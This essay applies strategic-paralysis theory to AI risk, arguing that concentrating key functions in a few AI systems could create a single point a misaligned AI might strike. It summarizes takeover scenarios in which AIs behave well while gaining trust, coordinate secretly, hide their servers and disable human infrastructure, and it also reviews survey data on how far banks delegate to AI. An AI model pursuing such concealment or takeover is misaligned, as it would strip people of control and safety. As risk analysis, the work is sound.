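# Delegation to AI and the Creation of a Center of Gravity for Humanity

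## What is a center of gravity, and why does strategic paralysis need one?

Strategic paralysis is the theory that an attacker can win a war by making an adversary unable to decide, communicate or act, without destroying its forces or its population. British and American officers developed the theory after the First World War, mostly with tanks and aircraft in mind. Later versions rely on the center of gravity, an older idea from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831). A center of gravity is the part of an adversary's system on which the rest depends, so losing it has effects far beyond that part.

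The same theory underlies an argument about artificial intelligence. Humanity seems to have no center of gravity, because no single organization or machine keeps everybody fed and governed, but people could create one by running finance, defense, communications and logistics through a few AI systems. A misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept) might then be able to disable human resistance without mass killing. Much of that argument depends on what paralysis requires, which soldiers have disputed for a century.

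### Clausewitz's metaphor

In physics, an object's center of gravity is the point where its weight balances in every direction, and a hard enough blow there can tip the object over. Clausewitz seems to have picked up the term from lectures by Paul Erman, a Berlin physicist who also taught at the Prussian war college that Clausewitz directed. Clausewitz used it more than fifty times in his unfinished treatise *On War* but never gave it a technical definition.

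In the standard English translation, Clausewitz writes about "sources" of enemy strength. Antulio Echevarria points out in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003) that the German word for source does not occur in those passages. He interprets a center of gravity as a focal point that holds a force together and gives it direction, rather than as a strength or a weakness.

Clausewitz's examples fit this reading fairly well. For Alexander the Great and Frederick the Great, the center of gravity was the army, because each man's power would have collapsed without it. In a country torn by factions, it is usually the capital, and in a small state that relies on a stronger one, it is the protector's army. In an alliance, it is the interests the members share, and in a popular uprising, it is the leaders and public opinion.

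Clausewitz applied the idea to the campaign of 1814. Napoleon faced a Prussian army under Blücher and a larger Austrian one under Schwarzenberg. He beat Blücher, then drove back Schwarzenberg, but finished off neither, and a month later the allies defeated him. Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have kept hitting Blücher. Blücher had fewer men, but his determination was pulling the Austrians along, and if the Prussians had collapsed, the Austrians would have gone home.

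The center of gravity need not be the biggest or strongest thing the enemy has, but it does require the enemy's parts to be connected. Clausewitz calls this connection *Zusammenhang* (interdependence, or hanging together). When the parts are only loosely connected, a blow to one does little to the others. Echevarria notes that Germany had to look for two centers of gravity in the First World War, one Anglo-French and one Russian.

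Later soldiers have interpreted the center of gravity in very different ways, partly because Clausewitz described it inconsistently. Seow Hiang Lee's *Center of Gravity or Center of Confusion* (1999) traces one disagreement to two parts of *On War*. Book 6, which Clausewitz regarded as a sketch, places the center of gravity where troops are most densely massed. Book 8 also includes capitals, alliances and public opinion. Officers who read only book 6 therefore look for the enemy's main army, while those who also read book 8 consider a much wider range of possibilities. Lee, a major in Singapore's air force, saw the result at an American staff college, where several groups of officers studied the same documents on a historical campaign and could not agree on where the centers of gravity lay.

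### Fuller and the army's brain

In the spring of 1918, the British officer J. F. C. Fuller responded to trench warfare by proposing an offensive for the following year, now known as Plan 1919. Fast medium tanks and aircraft would get past the front and strike the German headquarters to make the commanders lose control of their troops. Heavy tanks, infantry and artillery would then break the line, and cavalry, light tanks and infantry in trucks would chase the retreating Germans to keep them from re-forming.

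Fuller wanted the bombers to leave the German signal lines alone because he expected bad news to travel along them and spread panic.

The armistice of November 1918 came before anyone could try the plan, and the tank it relied on had not reached the army, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Fuller kept the idea and later wrote that an army's strength lies in its organization, which a brain controls. He compared the two ways of destroying it to bleeding a man to death through many small wounds and shooting him through the head. The National Interest's *Germany Almost Became The Victim of the World's First Blitzkrieg* treats radio jamming and cyberwarfare as modern versions of the second method.

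Plan 1919 aimed at an army. In the 1920s, airmen such as Hugh Trenchard in Britain and Billy Mitchell in the United States widened the target to a whole country, because aircraft could fly over the army and directly hit munitions plants, communications and transport.

David Fadok's *John Boyd and John Warden* (1995), a thesis for the US Air Force's school of strategy, describes what these schemes have in common. The German historian Hans Delbrück had distinguished two strategies of war: annihilation, which destroys the enemy's forces in battle, and attrition, which exhausts them. Fadok treats paralysis as a third. The attacker tries to win quickly by going around the enemy's forces and disabling whatever supplies and directs them. The attacker does not aim to kill, though people may still die, and hopes for the greatest effect from the least effort.

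Strategic paralysis needs a center of gravity because a small blow can have a large effect only if many other things depend on what it hits. If the enemy's parts run independently, each blow disables only one part, and the attacker has to wear the enemy down.

### Warden's rings and Boyd's tempo

Two American air force colonels gave the theory its modern forms. John Warden worked out his in late 1988, when he was looking for a systematic way to find centers of gravity. He described any adversary, from an industrial state to a drug cartel, as five concentric rings:

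1. Leadership, including the communications through which it commands.
2. Organic essentials, which for a state means energy, food and money.
3. Infrastructure, such as roads, airfields and most factories.
4. Population.
5. Fielded military forces.

The rings are ordered by importance, and the attacker should work from the inside out. Warden put leadership at the center because only leaders can make concessions or steer a country through a war. The inner rings also contain fewer targets, since a country has a handful of leaders and a few dozen essential facilities but millions of people. Knocking out the leadership should paralyze the whole system. If the leaders are out of reach, the attacker hits the outer rings, which causes partial paralysis and puts psychological pressure on the leaders. Each ring can itself be divided into five smaller rings, and those divided again, until the attacker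 identifies a specific target.

Timing mattered as much as the choice of targets. Warden estimated that a state has a few hundred vital targets, with perhaps ten aimpoints each. If an attacker hits one or two targets a day, the defenders have time to repair the damage, disperse and strengthen their defenses. Hitting a large share of the targets at nearly the same time, which Warden called parallel attack, leaves the defenders unable to respond.

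John Boyd's ideas began with air combat. In the Korean War he flew the F-86 Sabre against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which was the better aircraft in many respects. But the Sabre could switch between maneuvers more quickly, so a MiG pilot who had begun to answer one move was already facing another. Boyd later generalized this into the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that he thought every person and organization goes through. Whoever runs the cycle faster and more accurately keeps changing the situation before the opponent can finish responding. The opponent's actions fit the situation less and less, until confusion turns into panic and resistance stops.

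Boyd also reversed Clausewitz's argument. He thought an enemy has many hubs, which draw more strength from their links with one another than from anything inside them. An attacker should therefore cut the links, leaving the hubs intact but unable to cooperate.

Fadok compares Boyd and Warden using a scheme from the political scientist Robert Pape, which breaks an attack into its target, the effect that hitting the target is meant to trigger, and the result that should follow. Both men target the enemy's command and expect paralysis to follow. But Boyd gives commanders a way of thinking about minds and time, with few operational details, while Warden gives them a list of physical targets.

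Fadok finds a weak point in each theory. Boyd assumes that the enemy has to care about tempo, but an enemy may choose not to. In 1938 Mao Zedong proposed to beat Japan's much stronger army by prolonging the war, and the Vietnamese later used a similar strategy against France and the United States.

Warden wrote that an enemy's combat effectiveness is its physical strength multiplied by its moral strength, so if physical strength falls to zero, effectiveness does too, however high morale may be. The arithmetic is right, but Fadok objected that reducing physical strength all the way to zero amounts to annihilation, which Warden himself called rare, difficult and full of unintended consequences. At anything above zero, morale still matters. Warden's theory also has little room for an enemy who reacts. He answered that parallel attack leaves no time for reaction, which Fadok found hard to imagine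 in a real war.

### The critics, and Iraq in 1991

Echevarria raises the most fundamental objection, that an enemy may have no center of gravity to hit. He argues that an enemy has none if its parts are not connected enough, and that planners who assume one will end up applying the term to whatever seems most important. He doubted that American successes in Afghanistan would bring down al-Qaeda cells in Europe or Singapore. He thought a shared hatred of apostasy united the cells, and that bombing was a poor tool against it.

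Warden thought his rings described a guerrilla band as well as a state, but he allowed one exception, which seems a large concession. He wrote that when a whole people rises against an invader so terrible that surrender offers no hope, each person becomes a separate strategic entity, leaving the attacker no center to strike.

In *Can Clausewitz's "Center of Gravity" Survive the Digital Age?* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), Norman Mitchell argues that the concept is no longer useful against advanced militaries. In Clausewitz's day, armies fought on land and sea with short-range weapons, and a nation's main strength was easy to identify. Modern forces also fight in the air, in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum, with overlapping systems that back one another up. Mitchell recommends that planners list the enemy's critical capabilities in every domain, along with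 each one's requirements and vulnerabilities, instead of looking for a single center.

This is good advice for planners, but it may seem to prove more than it does about how connected forces are. Mitchell describes cyberspace as interwoven with all the other domains, so forces spread over six domains may still depend on the same networks. In that case, spreading them out hides their shared dependence without removing it. Planners who followed his method would look for such dependencies, and he grants that their plans would bring down a center of gravity if one existed.

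In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape compared air campaigns meant to force governments to give in, including those against Germany, Japan, North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, and concluded that strikes on leadership rarely produce victory by themselves. Leaders are hard to find and kill, their successors may carry on the war, and it is difficult to cut a government off from its army completely. He argued that air campaigns worked when they made the enemy's military plans unworkable, mostly by hitting the forces that had to carry them out. Warden has a partial reply, since his theory never depended on killing the leader and gives the attacker four other rings to target. But it does put leadership first, and Pape's cases are evidence against that ordering.

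The Gulf War of 1991 should have tested Warden's theory. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, his planning office in the Pentagon used the five rings to design a strategic air campaign. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq and its army for more than five weeks, and a ground offensive then drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait in about four days. Warden concluded that the outcome had validated his theory.

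But the planners had not agreed on what they were aiming at. According to Echevarria, the regional commander named three centers of gravity: Saddam Hussein, the Republican Guard, and Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear infrastructure. The air commander named twelve, each a set of targets, including railroads and ports. Lee quotes Eliot Cohen, who directed the official survey of the air war, on how commanders struggled over which targets should come first. Cohen also asked whether anyone can identify a center of gravity before the event, or only afterwards.

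Echevarria thinks the concept of a center of gravity did not apply to the Gulf War, because Clausewitz meant it for wars that aim at the enemy's total defeat and the coalition's aim was limited. Pape credited the coalition's success to the attacks on Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait. Saddam Hussein, the center of the innermost ring, stayed in power for another twelve years.

The campaign cannot settle the dispute because the coalition struck the leadership, power system, transport network and army in the same few weeks, and any of these attacks, or all of them together, could have been decisive. The other famous cases are also open to doubt. Boyd saw the fall of France in 1940 as a collapse of the defender's will, but an article in War on the Rocks argues that most campaigns admired as examples of paralysis depended on how much damage the attacker could inflict. A second War on the Rocks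 article argues that long air campaigns against supply lines have won wars, and that the vision of one decisive blow has distracted people from them. History offers at best a few clear examples of paralysis, so the theory deserves less confidence than its inventors had in it.

### Four conditions for paralysis

The following list of what paralysis needs is my reading of the theory, based on the points where individual theorists or critics thought it would break down. None of them wrote such a list.

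1. The parts of the adversary's system depend on a common point.
2. The attacker can reach that point.
3. The effect of losing it spreads faster than the adversary can repair it.
4. No fallback exists. A fallback is another way of doing the work, by people or by a different system, that is ready when the usual one fails.

Condition 1 is Clausewitz's requirement that the enemy's parts be connected. The common point that connects them can be a person, like Blücher, a network, or something intangible, such as an alliance's shared interest.

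Airmen cared most about Condition 2 because aircraft could reach targets that armies could not. Warden noted that by the end of 1943, Germany could make serious attacks only on the populations and fielded forces of its main enemies. Any centers of gravity the Allies had farther in were safe.

Condition 3 covers both parallel attack and Boyd's tempo. Mao's strategy works against it, because an adversary who can prolong the fight has time to repair and adapt. Fuller's decision to spare the signal lines also falls under this condition, because he meant to use the enemy's own connections to spread the damage. Of the definitions Lee compares, his own comes closest to it. He defines a center of gravity as something that, once affected, sets off a cascading deterioration.

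Condition 4 comes from a remark in Fadok's notes that an enemy may have no vulnerable center of gravity because its system is redundant or resilient. Warden used the same idea when he put the brain at the center of the body. He observed that a machine can do the work of the heart or lungs, but nothing can replace the brain.

Repair restores the part that failed, whereas a fallback does without it, at least for a while. If the grid goes down, a hospital can fall back on its generator until the fuel runs out, and engineers have that long to repair the grid. Paralysis needs all four conditions at once. Pape's findings about leadership strikes can be put in these terms. An army that can fight on under its own officers does not depend on the capital closely enough to meet condition 1, and a successor who takes over is a fallback.

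Engineers have terms for some of this. A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system because nothing else can do its job, which roughly combines conditions 1 and 4. A monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, is many separate users relying on the same or nearly the same system. A common-mode failure happens when several supposedly independent components fail together from one shared cause.

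A monoculture can meet condition 1 without appearing to. Suppose ten hospitals each own a generator, all of the same model with the same faulty valve. No generator is a single point of failure for the group, and a map of the equipment would show ten independent backups. Yet one cold night could stop all ten, and a hospital that planned to borrow power from its neighbor would have no fallback. The common point is the design, which has no location on the map. Clausewitz's metaphor allows for this, because an object's center of gravity can lie outside the object, as a boomerang's does.

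## Why might humanity lack a center of gravity now, and how could delegating to AI create one?

Anyone who wanted to paralyze all of humanity would have trouble finding a target. The first of the four conditions for paralysis is that the parts depend on a common point, and humanity seems not to meet it because its parts run largely on their own.

### Many states and no common command

The 193 member states of the United Nations keep separate armies and issue roughly 180 currencies, and nine of them have nuclear weapons. There is no world power grid. Texas runs its own grid, and the eastern and western halves of Japan use different frequencies, so they can send each other only a little electricity. Hundreds of millions of farms grow the world's food, and many of the families on them eat what they grow.

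No single authority commands humanity. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a US Marine Corps journal, borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word "singleton" for a single authority that makes decisions at the highest level of human organization. Zweibelson notes that no empire, ideology or dictator has become one in more than forty centuries. In Warden's five-ring scheme, humanity would be a target with no leadership in the innermost ring.

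Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cite this dispersion as a reason to doubt quick arguments for extinction. People live far apart, rely on infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt. An AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors.

Dispersion protects humanity less well against paralysis, because paralysis does not require reaching everybody. A family that grows its own food could survive the collapse of banking, but it could not shut down a data center on another continent. The people who could shut one down work for a limited number of governments, armies, utilities and technology companies, and they depend on electronic communications far more than the family does. Counting the world's 193 states may therefore be a misleading way to count the independent parts that matter.

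*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong written with extensive help from AI, collects several historical examples of small forces that won by seizing a few points. In its account, Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with a few hundred Spaniards, and the command structure that held millions of people together collapsed. The Bolsheviks took the telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations of Petrograd in October 1917, and their rivals failed to organize a response.

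Both cases are weaker evidence than they look. Disease and a civil war had already damaged the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived, and Inca rulers held out in the mountains until 1572. The Bolsheviks fought a civil war for years after taking the capital. Seizing the center gave both attackers a large advantage but did not end resistance. Humanity today is also far less centralized than either society was.

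### Dependences that humanity already shares

Humanity does depend on some shared systems and suppliers. Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that crosses between continents. Navigation satellites supply the precise time that phone networks and banks use. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan.

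None of these quite meets all four conditions. Hundreds of cables cross the seabed and repair ships are on standby, so cutting a few mostly slows traffic. The United States, Russia, China and the European Union each run their own global satellite navigation system, although a severe solar storm could disturb all four at once, a common-mode failure. If the chip factories stopped, replacing them would take years, but the chips already in use would keep working.

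The internet's routing system probably comes closest to a center of gravity today. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another where to send traffic. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts that the protocol dates from 1989, came without built-in security, and has at times let a single mistake or hijack divert or drop the traffic of whole countries. Nobody can switch it off to replace it, because the internet would stop. The common point of failure is a design, as with the faulty valve in the ten hospitals' generators. Even so, engineers at thousands of separate networks understand the protocol and can correct bad routes, often within hours.

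Each of these dependencies also covers only some functions. A center of gravity for humanity would have to connect finance, defense, communications and logistics, and be hard to repair or do without.

### The argument in five premises

AI could become such a center because the same kind of system can do work in all four fields. The argument runs as follows:

1. People delegate key functions in finance, defense, communications and logistics to AI.
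2. The delegation converges on a few AI systems.
3. Fallbacks decay until the dependence becomes critical. A critical dependence is one in which a function stops without the AI, and nobody can restore it by other means before serious harm is done.
4. A misaligned AI controls those systems or can disable them.
5. Stopping those systems would disable human resistance.

If all five hold, a misaligned AI could defeat humanity without mass killing. Each premise supplies something that paralysis needs:

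| Premise | Condition for paralysis |
|---|---|
| 1. Delegation | Part of condition 1: the functions depend on AI |
| 2. Convergence | The rest of condition 1: they depend on the same AI |
| 3. Decay of fallbacks | Condition 4: no fallback exists |
| 4. Control by a misaligned AI | Condition 2: the attacker can reach the common point |
| 5. Loss of resistance | Condition 3: the effect spreads faster than people can repair it |

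Premise 2 is needed because delegation alone does not create a common point of failure. If ten thousand firms handed their work to ten thousand unrelated AI systems, every firm would depend on AI, but no single failure would stop them all. The firms would converge if, for example, they all used copies of one model or if their different models ran on the same cloud provider's computers.

Suppose an army orders its fuel through an AI system, and the system stops. The depots are full, but nobody knows which truck should go where. If the quartermasters can go back to telephones and paper within two days, the delay ends there. But if the last people who knew how retired years ago, and the records exist only inside the system, the trucks stay parked. The second outcome depends on Premise 3, which could come true through ordinary budget decisions.

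Premise 5 and condition 3 are the loosest match in the table, because premise 5 involves more than speed. The stopped machines must also impair people's ability to organize before engineers get the machines working again. Premise 4 makes this more plausible, because a misaligned AI could keep obstructing the repair, whereas everybody wants the system back after an ordinary outage.

Premises 1 to 3 describe human choices, and all three could come true without any misaligned AI. Those choices would create a center of gravity that a hostile government or a software fault could also hit. Premises 4 and 5 add the attack and its effect.

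Since the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and all were independent, the conclusion would have a 0.8⁵ chance, or about 33 percent. The premises are not independent, though, because the same wish to save money encourages delegation, convergence and the decay of fallbacks. If those three always came together, the figure would be 0.8³, or about 51 percent. The 80 percent is only illustrative, and nobody has measured these probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the whole chain.

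The five premises also do not show that the effects would be permanent. Paralysis is useful in war because the victor's army can then dictate terms. An AI that stopped the world's payments and deliveries for a month, and did nothing else, would cause a terrible but temporary disruption.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two quantities. *H* is the effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people avoid losing that influence for good, given that some dangerous process has begun. They call *H* conceptual shorthand without a calibrated scale, and they give no estimate of *Q*. A paralyzing attack would push *H* toward 0 very quickly, but people could still recover if *Q* stayed high. To lower *Q* as well, the AI would have to stay powered and running while people were disabled, and would need robots, weapons or human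 allies by the time people recovered. An argument that ends with premise 5 leaves out this substantial extra requirement.

### Who has argued for which part

No earlier work appears to make this argument in the language of paralysis theory, though a staff-college thesis or blog post could easily have escaped notice. Zweibelson, writing from the military side, comes fairly close. He considers an AI singleton that takes over central decision-making for whole societies, including their nuclear strategy, but he is mainly interested in how such a machine would change war and whether people could still understand it. The argument joins the literature on paralysis in war with the literature on how people might lose control of AI, where several writers have defended parts of it.

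In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the fullest case that delegation to AI will continue. They call the process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society as AI replaces them step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power. Competition can drive this even if nobody wants the overall result. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply loses customers to a firm that does not, and a government that refuses to use AI in its offices or army risks falling behind its rivals.

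Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the result would be bad for people even if everything kept running smoothly. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have needed workers and customers, so institutions had to respond when people went on strike, emigrated, or refused to buy or serve. Once AI does the work, this pressure weakens, and institutions can drift away from what people want. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes the political outcome in their account as a state that AI runs effectively but without means of democratic participation.

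For paralysis, the mechanism mainly supports premises 1 and 3. Competition that makes human work uneconomic also removes the reason to pay for human skills, so the people who could have served as a fallback find other jobs or retire. The mechanism supports premise 2 less, because competition could just as easily leave dozens of rival AI suppliers in business.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system ends civilization or permanently cripples it. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs build up over years. They reduce society's resilience by weakening economies, democratic institutions and public trust, until a modest shock sets off failures that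 spread from one system to the next and become irreversible.

The center-of-gravity argument combines her two versions, since the dependence accumulates slowly and the attack that exploits it is sudden. Her account suggests why a blow that society would absorb today could succeed later, although the shock she describes need not come from an AI or be deliberate.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a pathway in which people hand over important decisions because AI seems more capable or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together the handovers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the rules. Officials may end up with formal authority but no real influence, and the loss is permanent if there is no realistic way to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki say delegation alone doesn't lead to this outcome, because people can delegate work and still keep the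 power to replace whoever or whatever does it. They add that automation can make an economy more stable if it comes with redundancy and reliable fallbacks. Premise 3 therefore needs its own evidence beyond a high rate of AI adoption.

They also distinguish common-mode failure from propagation, in which the failure of one service brings down another that relied on it. Premise 2 mostly concerns common-mode failure, but premise 5 needs propagation, because the stopped systems have to cause resistance to fail. Evidence that many AI systems make the same mistakes would support premise 2 without showing that a breakdown would spread beyond those systems.

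Paul Christiano's 2019 post "What failure looks like" contains more of the argument than any of the other accounts. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined that training might accidentally produce some systems that seek influence. These systems would behave well as long as being useful was the best way to gain influence, and people would give them more and more to do. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster would push a few automated systems into conditions they were not trained for. Their errors would disrupt other systems, and many would fail together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. The influence-seeking systems would then gain more by taking what they could than by cooperating, and society would be too dependent on automation to recover.

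This scenario combines premises 3, 4 and 5. It differs from a planned strike because no single attacker chooses the moment and an outside shock does much of the damage. It also does not need premise 2. Many different systems fail together because they are connected and face the same disturbance.

Holden Karnofsky makes the strongest claims about what AIs could do if they turned on people, and his argument assumes very little dependence on AI. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, starts from an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. Using cost figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train such a system could then run several hundred million instances of it for about a year each. That number is equivalent to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population,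 and the instances could earn money to run more.

He expects people to place these AIs throughout the economy, possibly in control of robots and weapons, because it would be profitable. The AIs would mostly behave while their numbers grew, as a population does before a revolution. He says they might then win by infiltrating computer systems worldwide until they could disable or control most of everyone else's equipment, which is close to strategic paralysis. Other routes he mentions, such as overwhelming military force or biological weapons, count as annihilation.

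Karnofsky thinks a world with few AIs might be more dangerous in many ways, since one system could then copy itself with little competition for server space. If he is right, refusing to delegate would not make people safe. The center-of-gravity argument matters most for an AI that would lose an open war, because it might still win by shutting down systems that people depend on. An AI strong enough to win an open war would not need that dependence.

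Karnofsky also considers the objection that if many companies and governments have their own AIs, these will balance one another. He grants that this works against many frightening stories about new technology. But he thinks it fails if the AIs have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with one another, because only the total strength on each side would then count. Coordination could therefore stand in for premise 2, since ten rival systems that secretly acted together would work as one common point. The objection would still have force if AIs from different developers had trouble trusting one another or had goals that differed from one another's. In his short reply, Karnofsky assumes that they would cooperate.

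His scenario also gives the AIs a center of gravity. Most of their servers would be in a few places, and people who saw the danger early could attack those sites or shut them down. The AIs would therefore first need what he calls a headquarters, property where their servers would be safe. Human allies might rent it, or it might be hidden inside a company that believed its AIs were working normally.

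### Gradual disempowerment needs no attack

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires no hostile act. Even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, people could still lose influence because the institutions around them no longer needed them. There would be no moment of defeat, and there might be nobody to fight. The center-of-gravity argument, by contrast, requires a misaligned AI to use dependence on AI against humanity. If every AI stayed aligned and secure, premises 1 to 3 would leave humanity fragile but not defeated.

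People could lose most of their influence to AI without any single system being able to paralyze them. This would be the case if hundreds of competing AI companies took over nearly all work, and voters and workers no longer mattered much. A single misaligned system could also paralyze people who still govern themselves. This could happen if people held most jobs and ran real elections, but one AI system dispatched the electricity, cleared the payments and routed the freight, and nobody could do these things by hand. Splitting up the suppliers would help in the second case but do little in the first.

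The arguments overlap, mainly in premises 1 and 3, so an objection to the slow half of gradual disempowerment may also count against the center-of-gravity argument.

### Would people let the dependence grow?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published an objection of this kind in August 2026. He credited the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues with bringing economics, culture and politics into the discussion. But he found them technologically deterministic, because they treat technology as developing by its own momentum and society as adjusting to it.

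Jedlička's main evidence is that the scenarios in both accounts contain only positive feedback, which reinforces a process, and no negative feedback, which would slow or reverse it. In these scenarios, more AI weakens institutions, weaker institutions lead to more AI, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He considers this implausible because new technologies have provoked political movements and organized resistance in the past. He quotes the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, and some trends to reverse.

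The criticism applies directly to premises 1 and 3. If people saw their fallbacks disappearing, some would object, and governments might require banks and armies to keep staff who could work without AI.

One reply is that the center-of-gravity argument assumes less than the scenarios Jedlička criticizes. People need only become dependent on AI in a limited number of functions, not lose influence over society as a whole. Opposition usually forms around losses people can see, such as jobs. The public has much less to protest about when a bank moves its payment clearing to a new AI system or a port lets one assign its cranes.

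Another reply comes from Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms, which includes path dependence and lock-in, in which earlier choices become too hard to reverse. Resistance may therefore come too late. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives several examples. Regulators can legally close a large failing bank, but they often rescue it because a collapse would freeze credit. Aviation authorities know that their traffic control systems are old and fragile, but they cannot ground all flights while they install new ones.

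These cases support the reply only in part. Banks and control towers show that a flawed system can be very hard to remove, but not that people forget how to work without it, which premise 3 also requires. Some of the same institutions keep engineers on hand because everyone knows the system is fragile.

Social reactions can also make the damage worse. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which depositors who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. For Jedlička, this shows that people respond to their interpretation of events, which he thinks could shift attitudes against AI. The same mechanism could help an attacker. If one payment system stopped, customers might empty accounts at banks that still worked, and the effect would spread faster than the technical fault. Fuller was counting on something similar in 1918 when he wanted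 the bombers to leave the German signal lines intact.

Uneven adoption between countries is harder to answer. The United States and China, for example, seem unlikely to give control of their armies to the same AI system. If each came to depend on its own, humanity would have at least two centers of gravity, as Germany's enemies had in the First World War. An attacker would then have to reach both at nearly the same time, or one side could repair the other.

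## How far do finance, defense, communications and logistics already run through AI?

Premises 1 and 2 are that organizations hand key functions to AI and that they converge on a few systems. Surveys and contracts from 2025 and 2026 partly test both. Finance has by far the best figures, because central banks can question the firms they supervise. There is little public evidence for defense, communications and logistics, and much of it comes from companies describing their own products.

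### Three levels of reliance

An organization can rely on AI in three ways that matter for paralysis:

1. Advice. The AI suggests something, and a person decides and carries it out.
2. Supervised action. The AI does the work, and people approve it, check it or can stop it.
3. Critical dependence. This is the state that premise 3 describes, in which people can no longer do without the AI.

A bank that lends to small shops could use AI as an adviser that scores each application while a loan officer decides. The AI could instead act under supervision, approving small loans itself while an officer reviews a sample. The bank depends on the AI critically once no officer can judge an application unaided, no other scoring system is ready, and shops would fail while waiting for loans.

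Critical dependence has little to do with how much freedom the AI has. Loan officers who have relied on AI credit scores for ten years may be unable to assess borrowers without them, even though they still sign every loan. Another bank might let an AI approve loans without supervision and suffer little if the AI stopped working, because its customers could wait a week.

Most surveys record only whether a firm uses AI, so they count a company whose staff polish emails with a chatbot the same as one whose warehouse would stop without its AI model. To identify critical dependence, someone would have to switch the AI off for a few days and observe the effects, and few firms want to do that.

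Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20 percent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The US Census Bureau's business survey found a similar share, a little under a fifth of firms, at the end of 2025. But a European Central Bank (ECB) survey from about the same time found that 38 percent of euro area firms made at least moderate use of AI, which should be a stricter standard than using it at all. The surveys define AI differently and cover different kinds of firms.

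Only 7 percent of firms in the same ECB survey reported significant use of AI, as Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, told the European Parliament in September 2026, according to Eunews' *Lagarde warns of an AI "bubble"* (2026). These firms are the most likely to depend critically on AI, though a firm can use AI heavily and still manage without it.

### Finance

Banks have adopted AI much faster than the average firm. In her speech *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 1 October 2026), Lagarde said that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI.

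Financial firms have given AI much less authority. In a 2026 survey, 5 percent of asset managers let AI act autonomously or semi-autonomously on investment recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Lagarde expected that the share might rise, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026). This figure and the one for AI use cover different kinds of firms, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest a wide gap between having AI and giving it authority to act.

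A single British survey shows the same gap. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 percent used AI. About 80 percent had deployed AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. Only 2 percent had deployed agents with broad autonomy, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

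That 2 percent is probably about two firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) bases most of its detailed findings on the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, so they describe those firms rather than the whole sector. Most of the agents make recommendations that a person then decides on and executes. Firms were willing to use agents for coding, internal work and messages to customers. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

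Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described a similar division in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In online shopping, agents mostly recommend and people still pay. Technology firms, payment companies and merchants are working to automate payment, and Breeden doubted that a person could realistically stay in the loop for every action an agent takes. If she is right, the low figures for autonomy reflect what firms are comfortable with in 2026 and are a poor guide to 2030.

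Counting firms also doesn't show where the important systems are. In the British survey, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43 percent of all AI systems and 62 percent of the "high-materiality" ones, roughly those whose failure would matter most. So even when 86 percent of firms say yes, a handful of large firms may do most of the delegating, and trouble at those firms would likely spread furthest.

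None of these figures measures critical dependence. In finance, the closest case is probably fraud detection. Software trained on past transactions checks card payments in a fraction of a second, which staff could not do by hand. But a bank that lost its model could fall back on fixed rules, such as refusing large payments from abroad. It would lose more money to fraud and turn away more honest customers, but most payments would still go through. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that the ECB also wants banks to tell customers to keep enough cash in case their bank goes down. Cash works as a fallback as long as shops accept it.

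In finance, Premise 1 is thus well supported for advice, weakly supported for consequential action, and untested for critical dependence. But finance already depended critically on ordinary software, for example to settle interbank payments, before generative AI arrived. The question for the center-of-gravity argument is whether AI becomes a necessary part of these systems or remains an addition that banks could remove.

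### Who supplies the banks

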